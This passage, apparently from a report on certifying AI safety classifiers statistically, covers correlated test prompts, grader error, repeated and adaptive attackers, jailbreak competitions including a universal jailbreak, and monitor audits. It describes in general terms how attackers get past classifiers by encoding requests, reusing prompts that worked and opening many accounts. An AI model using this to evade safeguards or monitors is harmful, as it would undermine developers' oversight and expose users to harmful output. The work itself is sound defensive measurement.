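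If the developer doesn't know which prompts share a source, software can group them by text similarity. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this and uses the number of groups as the effective sample size. That number is accurate only to the extent that similarly worded prompts fail together. Two requests disguised with the same encoding may look different but get past the classifier for the same reason.

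### When the correlation is unknown

A test with no misses can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ, because the results don't vary between or within templates and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero in this case, so it fails in the same way as the Wald interval.

A developer could take ρ from an earlier test, as Qiu did with pilot tests, but the right value depends a lot on what is being measured. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for mathematics templates and 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, pilot estimates of ρ for the mathematics templates ranged from 0 to 0.61, and with 10 templates, intervals widened to allow for the correlation still contained the true score only 76 percent of the time. Estimating ρ from a good classifier's rare misses would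 be at least as hard.

The bound is somewhat uncertain even when the correlation is known. The table shows what 10,000 clean prompts from 100 templates establish at 95 percent confidence under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.03% |
| ρ = 0.5, beta-binomial model | 0.58% |
| ρ = 0.5, effective sample size | 1.5% |
| No assumption about ρ | 2.95% |

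Kaur calls the effective sample size a rough guide because the design effect describes only the variance. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, which assumes that miss rates vary between templates according to a beta distribution. In this case, however, the beta-binomial bound is riskier. A correlation of 0.5 could also arise if the classifier caught every variant of most templates and missed about half the variants of the rest. A classifier with that pattern and a true miss rate just above 0.58 percent would pass the clean test about 31 percent of the time. The bound from the effective sample size would still hold, because at a miss rate of 1.5 percent, about 3 percent of templates would have missed variants, and a random sample of 100 templates would include none of these about 5 percent of the time.

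The safest course is to bound the rate across templates by counting one randomly chosen variant of each. This gives 100 independent cases and a bound of 2.95 percent. It requires no value for ρ, but the templates must be independent draws from the target population. Certifying 0.1 percent takes 2,995 templates with one prompt each, which is fewer than a third of the prompts in the example. Writing that many templates is harder work, though, and adding variants does little to reduce the number needed. If the correlation were known to be 0.5, using two variants of each template would reduce the requirement to about 2,250 templates, and no number of variants could reduce it below about 1,500.

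### Graders that overlook misses

A grader is a person or program that decides whether a case is harmful. If a grader labelling a sample of live traffic recognises every harmful case the classifier catches but only 80 percent of those it misses, a true miss rate of 0.1 percent will be recorded as about 0.08 percent. The developer then needs 3,744 cases without a recorded miss to certify a true miss rate of 0.1 percent.

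Discarding harmful cases can do more damage. If the grader throws out 1 percent of them as harmless or too ambiguous, and the classifier lets all of those through, the true failure rate could be about 1.1 percent even though the test bounds it at 0.1 percent on the remaining cases. The grader and the classifier could plausibly make mistakes on the same cases when both are language models trained on similar data. More test cases don't help, because the grader will discard the same kinds again. To show that the grader discards fewer than 0.05 percent of harmful cases, the developer would have to give it 5,990 cases that people had labelled harmful, and the grader would have to keep them all.

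Blocking can also hide the evidence a grader needs. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a self-driving car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. The tester has to use data recorded before the intervention to work out what would have happened without it. For a classifier that blocks a chatbot's answers, a tester could rerun the request in a closed system with the blocking switched off. Salako and Muhammad also require a labelling rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't use the monitor's score, since a grader who sees the score may just agree with it.

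### Correcting for a grader's errors

A developer can correct for a grader's errors by measuring them on cases that people have labelled. The correction is simplest if every test case is a harmful request and a failure means that a harmful answer gets past the classifier. (This is a rate per harmful request. For a miss rate per harmful answer, the grader would also have to establish how many answers were harmful.) Let *s* be the share of real failures that the grader records, and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly records as failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the recorded rate, *r*, is on average sp + f(1 − p). Solving for *p* gives

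p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. The standard error of the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in *s* and *f*:

√[r(1 − r)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f),

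where people have labelled m₁ real failures and m₀ other cases.

Suppose a grader records 300 failures in 10,000 harmful requests, or 3 percent. In a separate human-labelled sample, it detected 180 of 200 real failures and wrongly marked 10 of 1,000 other cases as failures, so its sensitivity *s* is 0.9 and its false-positive rate *f* is 0.01. The corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.89, or 2.2 percent, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of about 2.9 percent. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of *f*, so running the grader on more requests would barely tighten the bound.

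*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a certification test. It converts the target for the true rate, p0, into a limit on the recorded rate, f + (s − f)p0, then lowers that limit to allow for sampling error in both sets of labels. In the example, a 3 percent target gives a limit of 3.67 percent before the allowance and 3.07 percent after it, so the recorded rate of 3 percent passes. In the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful answers, the test kept the rate of false certificates at about the planned 5 percent.

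The method breaks down for very low targets. With the same human-labelled sample and a 0.1 percent target, the limit falls to about 54 recorded failures in 10,000, but the grader would wrongly record an average of 100 for a perfect classifier. Giving a perfect classifier even a 50 percent chance of passing would take about 34,000 human-labelled cases without failures. It would be easier to drop the grader and label 2,995 cases by hand. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for future versions.

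Having people check every failure the grader records is usually better, because it removes the false records and leaves only the failures the grader missed as errors. If the grader is known to record 90 percent of real failures, 3,328 cases with no confirmed failure are enough for a 0.1 percent target. The 90 percent figure is hard to establish, because a classifier that fails once in a thousand requests produces only 200 real failures in 200,000. The developer would probably have to collect real failures from weaker classifiers or other models.

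### How reliable are model graders?

Borrowing failures from another system assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both systems. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains unbiased when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as those rates don't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in the rates. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so a small value magnifies calibration errors. In one comparison of two models, using the same calibration for both led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction.

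Asking the same grader to rate the same answer repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had the same model rate each answer ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and instructions, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

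Safety grading may be harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels on answers from four language models under five kinds of attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. The sample probably makes them look worse than they are, because people labelled only answers that another automated grader, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This excluded most obvious refusals, which any grader should get right. For the same reason, the study can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, which is the error that would produce false certificates.

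Human labels have errors too. The research team reviewed 90 of the labels it had bought and agreed with 95 percent of them. That is accurate enough to identify a grader that performs near chance, but a 5 percent disagreement rate is fifty times a target failure rate of 0.1 percent. For a target that low, several people should examine each possible miss, and the developer should also recheck a sample of the cases that the first labeller called harmless.

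### Reweighting to expected use

A test set may contain the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there would be 90.7 percent. Both testers would have got this answer if they had weighted their results by the real proportions.

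Wiesbrock's method extends this to complicated settings such as automated trains:

1. Describe the conditions of use as a set of classes, such as combinations of weather, track and obstacle, and model how often each occurs.
2. Assign every existing test case to a class.
3. Weight each result by the class's expected frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test.

The classes should be fine enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case in the same class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model of use is better than none. Every class that occurs in use must also appear in the test. Relabelling old cases is usually easier than collecting new ones, and the model of use can also help create synthetic cases in the right proportions.

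Wiesbrock warns that reweighting changes the significance level. For a clean test, the upper bound becomes about 3/n multiplied by the largest weight. In the earlier example, where encoded requests were 10 percent of the sample but 50 percent of harmful use, that weight is 5. A clean test of 2,995 cases then bounds the miss rate at 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, because it contains only about 300 encoded requests.

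A common formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish calculates the effective sample size of weighted data by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 1,080 cases and a bound of 0.28 percent, which is too low. If all the misses were among encoded requests, a classifier with a true miss rate just above 0.28 percent would pass about 19 percent of the time. Hait recommends such formulas only as a check on data already collected. A developer who knows the expected mix beforehand should sample in those proportions, which makes every weight 1.

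The same calculation applies if usage changes after the test. A shift of that size would make the bound five times looser, even though the classifier is the same. For the bound to hold for any mix of the tested categories, the developer needs 2,995 test cases in each one, with no failures. As with a joint certificate, this requires no correction for multiple tests.

Such a change is hard to notice because flagged traffic gives a distorted picture of it. If encoded and plain requests are equally common, but the classifier catches nearly all the plain ones and only half the encoded ones, encoded requests will make up about a third of the harmful traffic it flags. Weights based on flagged traffic would therefore understate the share of requests the classifier misses most, and attackers who learn what gets through will send more of it.

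## Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

A certificate for a 0.1 percent miss rate limits the share of harmful requests that get through, but a person who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of *B* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^B. This probability is 9.5 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 2,995. The smallest certification test also has 2,995 cases, because the calculation is the same.

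A developer who wants to keep the chance of any success in *B* independent attempts within a limit ε needs a miss rate of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/B). A test with no misses then requires

n = B × ln α / ln(1 − ε)

cases. For a 5 percent limit over 1,000 attempts, the miss rate has to be about 0.005 percent and the test needs 58,404 clean cases. Each attempt that the attacker can make costs the developer about 58 test cases.

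### Equal averages, unequal risks

These figures assume that every prompt has the same chance of getting through. One classifier might miss each harmful prompt 0.1 percent of the time, while another always misses the same 0.1 percent of prompts and catches the rest. Testing each randomly drawn prompt once cannot distinguish the two, because both have an average miss rate of 0.1 percent. Both need 2,995 clean cases.

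A person who wants an answer to one particular prompt and sends it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it past the first classifier at least once, and a 0.1 percent chance of getting it past the second. A person who tries 1,000 different prompts and needs only one to work has a 63 percent chance against either. Once a prompt has succeeded, the second classifier lets it through every time, while the first still stops it 99.9 percent of the time, so the second is much weaker against people who share prompts that work.

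Most real systems probably fall between these extremes. All five classifiers in the table have an average miss rate of 0.1 percent, so they would qualify for the same certificate. The middle rows use a beta distribution, in which a smaller parameter *a* concentrates the misses on fewer prompts.

| How the miss rate varies between prompts | A random prompt gets through within 1,000 attempts | Within 100,000 attempts |
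|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | 63% | practically 100% |
| Beta, *a* = 1 | 50% | 99% |
| Beta, *a* = 0.1 | 21% | 50% |
| Beta, *a* = 0.01 | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| One prompt in 1,000 always missed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found the same effect in language models in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They gave 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model, under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 answers to each prompt in each setting. A single attempt succeeded about 20 percent of the time in nearly all the settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts varied much more between settings, because in some settings more prompts had a small chance of success rather than almost none.

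They also criticise a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89 percent of prompts and another on 31 percent. The first figure came from the best of 392 answers to each prompt, and the second from a single answer. If each answer to a prompt has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 answers will be harmful about 98 percent of the time.

An average claim is also much weaker than a worst-case claim that no prompt has more than a stated chance of getting through. Sampling cannot establish a worst-case claim, because a prompt outside the sample might get through every time. It can only put an upper limit on the share of prompts that are so vulnerable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of encountering such prompts in deployment. If a share *s* of queries exceeds some level of risk, the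 probability that *n* new queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a share of one in a thousand and 1,000 new queries, this is again 63 percent.

Forecasting how bad the worst query will be is harder still. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolated from small test sets to 10,000 deployment queries. The mean absolute error, on a logarithmic scale, was 2.15 with 100 test queries and 1.29 with 1,000, so even the forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically wrong several-fold.

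### Predicting success over many attempts

Testers can learn how vulnerability varies by trying the same queries repeatedly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a modest number of attempts per query to predict the result of many more. Their method, SABER, assumes that each harmful query has its own fixed chance, θ, of producing a harmful answer on any attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. A query with chance θ survives *B* independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^B. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives

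share surviving = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + B) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + B)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × B^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The share of queries that have not yet produced a harmful answer therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts. Suppose 25 percent of queries have produced no harmful answer after 100 attempts. If all queries were equally vulnerable, about one in a million would still have produced none after 1,000 attempts. Under the power law with *a* at 0.37, a value from one of the experiments, the share would be about 11 percent. It is higher because the most vulnerable queries tend to produce harmful answers first, and those that remain are less vulnerable.

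SABER estimates *a* from the number of successful attempts on each query. Its most accurate version predicts the share of queries that will survive *B* attempts by multiplying the share that survived *n* attempts by (n/B)^a.

The experiments used 159 queries from HarmBench and covered twelve combinations of three automated attackers, two target models and two automated graders. For each combination, the team ran every query 10,000 times to measure what share of queries would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts, then predicted that share from 100 attempts per query. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each query's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. If a query has no successes in the first 100 attempts, the simpler method predicts zero risk for any number of attempts.

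In one combination, 75.2 percent of queries produced a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 74.3 percent, and the simpler method predicted 63.4 percent. The ranking of attackers could also change with the number of attempts. One attacker did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The remaining errors were mostly unsafe ones, because SABER underestimated risk in nine of the twelve combinations and overestimated it in two. Its largest error was an underestimate of 6 points. The beta distribution passed a statistical check of its fit in nine combinations.

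SABER would be harder to apply to a strong safety classifier because there would be few successful attacks to fit. In these experiments, between 72 and 100 percent of queries eventually produced a harmful answer. If the average success rate were 0.1 percent per attempt, trying 159 queries 100 times each would yield about 16 successes, which is very little evidence about how vulnerability varies between queries. With no successes, the best-fitting beta distribution assigns every query a success rate of zero and predicts no risk, the same fault as the Wald interval.

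Feng, Liu and colleagues also describe a version in which some queries never produce a harmful answer, so the success rate levels off below 100 percent. But 100 attempts are rarely enough to distinguish a query that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 attempts, and forecasts for a very persistent attacker depend on this difference.

### Why red-team queries are not a random sample

SABER treats repeated attempts on a query as independent, but attackers usually base their next attempt on earlier ones. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed automated attackers over successive rounds. In rounds 2 to 12, attacks that most resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure. The attackers also produced more attacks resembling successes than expected by chance.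 Early in one experiment, these made up 13.4 percent of new attacks, compared with an expected 9.3 percent.

Human attackers reuse successes too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 percent of all attempts and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 they submitted for judging. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. For several models, successes became more frequent at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method to reuse.

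Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for dependence between attempts. For one type of task, the paper reports a success rate of 4.82 percent with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96 percent. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. Because participants repeated and adapted their own attacks, the effective sample size was probably much smaller.

Some attacks also worked more reliably than the average suggests. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed in 0.5 percent of attempts, but it failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the team reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. In this respect, the models were closer to the classifier that always misses the same few prompts than to the one that has a small chance of missing any prompt.

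Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment, because participants divided their effort unevenly between models and strategies. The participants also saw more of each conversation than most real attackers would.

### Five days without a full success

Anthropic's public demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025 shows how misleading an early success rate can be. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one level, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked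 on all eight questions.

Suppose participants had spread 300,000 chats evenly over the seven days. After the fifth day, an analyst would have seen about 214,000 chats without a full success and, using the rule of three, would have estimated the success rate at below one in 71,000 chats. At that rate, there would have been at most 1.2 full successes on average in the last two days, but there were four. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been about 1 in 150.

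Learning may not explain the whole change, since clearing eight levels takes time and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. Both are also reasons the chats were not independent trials with a constant success rate. By the end of the week, participants were sending the same classifiers different prompts, because they could build on what they had learned. An e-process would not have solved this problem, because it cannot predict that attackers will improve after the test ends.

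### What a targeted audit can prove

Testers can also search for weaknesses, as an attacker would, instead of sampling at random. Zhou and colleagues ask what such a search can prove, and set up two null hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets a performance threshold. In their experiments, the minimum was 5 percent of inputs.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's search will reach a failing subgroup within a set budget of cases, and test only failing subgroups from then on.

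Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the system has a weakness, but rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows only that the system passed this audit, which could also happen if the auditor looked in the wrong places. Strictly, a pass shows that at least one subgroup tested from the end of the budget onwards met the threshold.

A pass is stronger evidence if the auditor is consistent, meaning that its search eventually settles on failing subgroups whenever any exist. Zhou and colleagues prove that as a consistent auditor's budget grows without limit, the two hypotheses become exact opposites, so a pass implies that no subgroup above the minimum size is failing. Random sampling combined with a program that learns where errors occur can be consistent, but the theorem does not establish how many cases any particular auditor needs.

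They also prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the budget runs out. Until then, an auditor who will never find a weakness may have the same results as one who is about to find one. An audit can still fail a system early. To pass a safety classifier with a target failure rate of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, an e-process would need at least 2,995 clean cases, counted from the end of the budget.

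The first experiment used 448 science questions and simulated a system whose accuracy on chemistry was below the 85 percent threshold. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the flawed system. An auditor that knew the weakness's location needed only 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no weakness, the adaptive auditors needed more cases to pass it, because they kept choosing the subgroups where it performed worst.

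The second experiment tested a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances from hospital notes. It agreed with human reviewers on 88 percent of 2,268 items, above the 83 percent threshold. But agreement was below the threshold in 11 of the 28 categories, and as low as 58 percent in one. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

The minimum subgroup size is a serious limitation for safety classifiers. A type of request that makes up 0.1 percent of harmful traffic and always gets through would be far too small for an audit with a 5 percent minimum, but it alone would bring the failure rate to the 0.1 percent target.

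### When failure erases progress

The risk from repeated attempts also depends on what attackers lose when they fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI agents attempting a dangerous task with several milestones. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and record whether it gets past. The same arithmetic would apply to an attack that must get past several safeguards in turn.

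The paper's example is a published record of an agent that failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The question is how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. Each try at one milestone counts as one attempt.

An agent with an 8.8 percent success rate at every milestone would fail all 40 attempts 2.5 percent of the time, so the 40 failures cannot rule out that rate. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006 percent at that rate. A run of four can end at any attempt from the fourth onwards, so the chance of completing the task in *B* attempts is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006 percent. This bound stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.

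If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record then certifies only 10 attempts. The table gives the formulas for a small success rate *p* at each milestone and shows how quickly the two cases diverge.

| | Failure erases all progress | Agent keeps all progress |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate chance of completing four milestones in *B* attempts | Bp⁴ | (Bp)⁴/24 |
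| Attempts certified by ten failures per milestone | 169 | 10 |
| Recorded failures needed to certify a million attempts, with a 0.01% limit on completion | about 1,200 | about 16 million |

These certificates assume that the agent cannot skip milestones or find another route. They also assume that its chance of success in deployment never exceeds the rate measured from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier. The evaluation does not test this second assumption, and a limit on the average success rate is not enough to satisfy it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, where a hidden factor makes every attempt succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor is favourable 1 percent of the time, the success rate at each milestone is 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates suggests a 0.01 percent chance of passing both on consecutive attempts, but the true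 chance is 1 percent. The same problem arises when an attacker already knows a method that works at every stage.

Attackers who learn from failures resemble the agent that keeps its progress, but a developer can make what they learn less useful by changing the safeguards. Anthropic says that outside the demonstration it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and update the classifiers when it finds a vulnerability. Closing accounts also limits the number of attempts. If a service closed each account after ten harmful requests, and each request independently had a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 1 percent chance of success per account. An attacker who could open 100 accounts would again have 1,000 attempts and a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

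## Rates too low to test directly

A classifier that faces more attempts needs a lower miss rate. To keep the chance of any success in 50 million independent attempts to about 5 percent, it needs a miss rate of one in a billion. Certifying that rate requires testing about three billion harmful cases without a miss. A system that checked 1,000 cases a second could run them in five weeks. But the developer would first have to find three billion independent harmful requests, and labelling them at a minute each would take 50 million hours.

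### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Levy and Perl's target of one failure in a billion hours comes from the requirement for critical systems in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

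In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

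They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs. In data from six experimental programs, the extrapolated rate became low enough only after programmers had removed between 9 and 58 bugs. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take at least 45,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. A developer who patches a classifier after every miss would probably see the same pattern.

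Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing at 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on injuries.

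Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe enough by test driving alone before release. A larger fleet would finish the required miles sooner but would not reduce their number. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but putting that many cars on public roads would be almost the same as releasing them.

### What the argument assumes

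All three papers rely on the same limit: *n* trials without a failure cannot by themselves show that the failure rate is much below 1/*n*. The papers assume that the tester sees only successes and failures, that the test resembles real use, and that the failure rate stays constant. If the test is unrepresentative or the rate changes, the tester needs more evidence. The papers also assume that nobody has strong grounds for confidence before the test and that the number of trials is limited.

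Testing time is less of a limit for classifiers than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month in use but could be tested ten times a second, the expected wait for a failure would be 16 days, even at their one-in-a-billion target. They excluded such systems because flight software receives ten or more inputs a second. Like those systems, a classifier can process tests far faster than it receives inputs from any one attacker, so the limit is the supply of independent, correctly labelled harmful cases. To use fewer cases, a developer has to use prior beliefs, choose cases more cleverly or reason about how the system works.

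### How much a prior can save

A Bayesian analysis can count evidence from outside the test. With a uniform prior, the probability that the miss rate is at most *p0* after *n* clean cases is

1 − (1 − p0)ⁿ⁺¹.

This is the zero-miss formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*, which is why the uniform prior saved only one case in the earlier comparison of methods. A more optimistic prior, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and *b*, replaces *n* with *n* + *b*. In effect, the developer adds *b* imaginary clean cases to the real ones.

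If a developer wants to claim a miss rate of one in a billion with 95 percent confidence after a million clean cases, the prior has to stand in for the other 2.995 billion clean cases needed. The developer must be 94.995 percent sure before the test that the classifier meets the target, and the million clean cases raise this to 95 percent. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for running time. An assessor with no prior knowledge needs to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for another billion without failure.

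Informative priors can be reasonable when a similar product has a long record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives the example of a new contrast agent for medical scans, which 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8 percent. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, so the paper uses a prior with that average and a 95 percent probability that the risk is below 0.75 percent. The bound then falls to 0.11 percent. But this prior already gives an 88 percent probability that the risk is below 0.11 percent, and the data from the 167 patients only raise it to 95 percent.

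A developer could similarly cite its earlier classifiers as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all of *n* earlier products met their targets, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method that produced them, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that someone knows the old ones met their targets. For a target of one in a billion, confirming that an old product met it is as difficult as confirming that the new one does.

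### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Few people can justify a complete prior, but an assessor may be able to defend one or two statements about the miss rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

For example, an assessor believes with probability *a* that the miss rate is at most *p1*, a design goal stricter than the target *p0*, and is unwilling to say more. The worst prior puts probability *a* on exactly *p1*, because of all the classifiers that meet the goal, one at *p1* is the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above *p0*, where an inadequate classifier is most likely to produce one. After *n* clean cases, the confidence that the classifier meets the target is at least

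a(1 − p1)ⁿ / [a(1 − p1)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p0)ⁿ].

The table shows how many failure-free test cases are needed to bring this to 95 percent, for a target of 0.1 percent and a design goal of 0.01 percent.

| Prior belief that the design goal is met | Clean cases needed | Chance that a borderline classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 1,731 | 18% |
| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

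An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the classifier meets the required rate needs 830 cases instead of 2,995. However, as the last column shows, a borderline classifier passes this shorter test 44 percent of the time, so the test does not keep the risk of a false certificate to 5 percent. The conclusion is only as reliable as the 90 percent figure, which is the assessor's own judgement of design work and earlier testing.

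Salako and Muhammad used this approach to study the effect of failure records that lack detail. In their illustrative scenario, an assessor is 90 percent confident that a self-driving car's monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, counting both misses and false alarms. If the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log would have recorded the type of error.

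After a single failure, knowing the type of failure can greatly increase the number of further correct decisions an assessor needs. Suppose the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure may need about 10 trillion more to regain 95 percent confidence, while one who doesn't needs roughly a thousandth as many. This is because, under the worst prior, a good monitor can be extremely unlikely to make that kind of error, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot put any minimum on how often a good monitor makes each kind of error, no number of further correct decisions will restore 95 percent confidence.

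The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method always uses the worst prior. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have produced the log and keep the lowest result. The kinds of harmful request that a classifier misses could matter in the same way.

If the assessor also doubts that successive decisions are independent, the worst-case confidence rises with the first clean decisions but eventually falls towards zero. A monitor with a high overall failure rate can still build up a very long clean record if it stays in easy conditions, so an extremely long clean run begins to look like evidence of easy conditions.

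### Sampling where misses are likely

Importance sampling draws more test cases from the kinds of input where misses seem likely, then weights each miss to correct for the oversampling. The heavier sampling of suspicious traffic described earlier works the same way.

The method can measure very low rates. Suppose one harmful request in a million uses a rare disguise, and the classifier misses 1 percent of those and nothing else. Its overall miss rate is one in 100 million. A plain sample of a million requests would contain about one disguised request and almost certainly no miss. If the tester instead draws 999,000 of the million cases from disguised requests, the sample will contain about 10,000 misses, and the estimate will be accurate to within a few percent.

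The other 1,000 cases have to represent the rest of the population, and each has a weight of about 1,000. If the classifier also misses every request of some unsuspected kind that makes up 0.1 percent of the population, there is a 37 percent chance that none of those 1,000 cases is of that kind. The estimate would then still be one in 100 million when the true rate is one in a thousand. A valid upper bound would avoid this mistake, but it would be loose, as it was for thinly sampled traffic, because 1,000 cases without a miss only limit the miss rate in the rest of the population to 0.3 percent.

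*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the conditions under which such an estimate becomes a guarantee. The weights must have a known maximum, and the confidence bound must hold at the actual sample size, not only in the limit. If the tester uses the running estimate to decide when to stop, the bound must also be anytime-valid. Under these conditions, a poor guess about where failures occur widens the bound but does not make it false.

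### Proof for some inputs and sampling for the rest

Ray and Thakkar mainly propose proving that a program works on most of its inputs and testing only the rest. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the branches in the program's code. An automated solver tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout a region. Where the proof fails, the tool samples inputs from the region. At each step, it chooses the action that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the effort it takes.

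In one example, a safety monitor always behaves correctly for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43 percent of use. A single call to the solver verifies all of these inputs, so the tool samples only from the remaining 0.57 percent, where each test is about 176 times as informative as a test drawn from all inputs.

If the unproven inputs make up a share *w* of use, the number of clean cases falls from 3/p0 to

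3w/p0.

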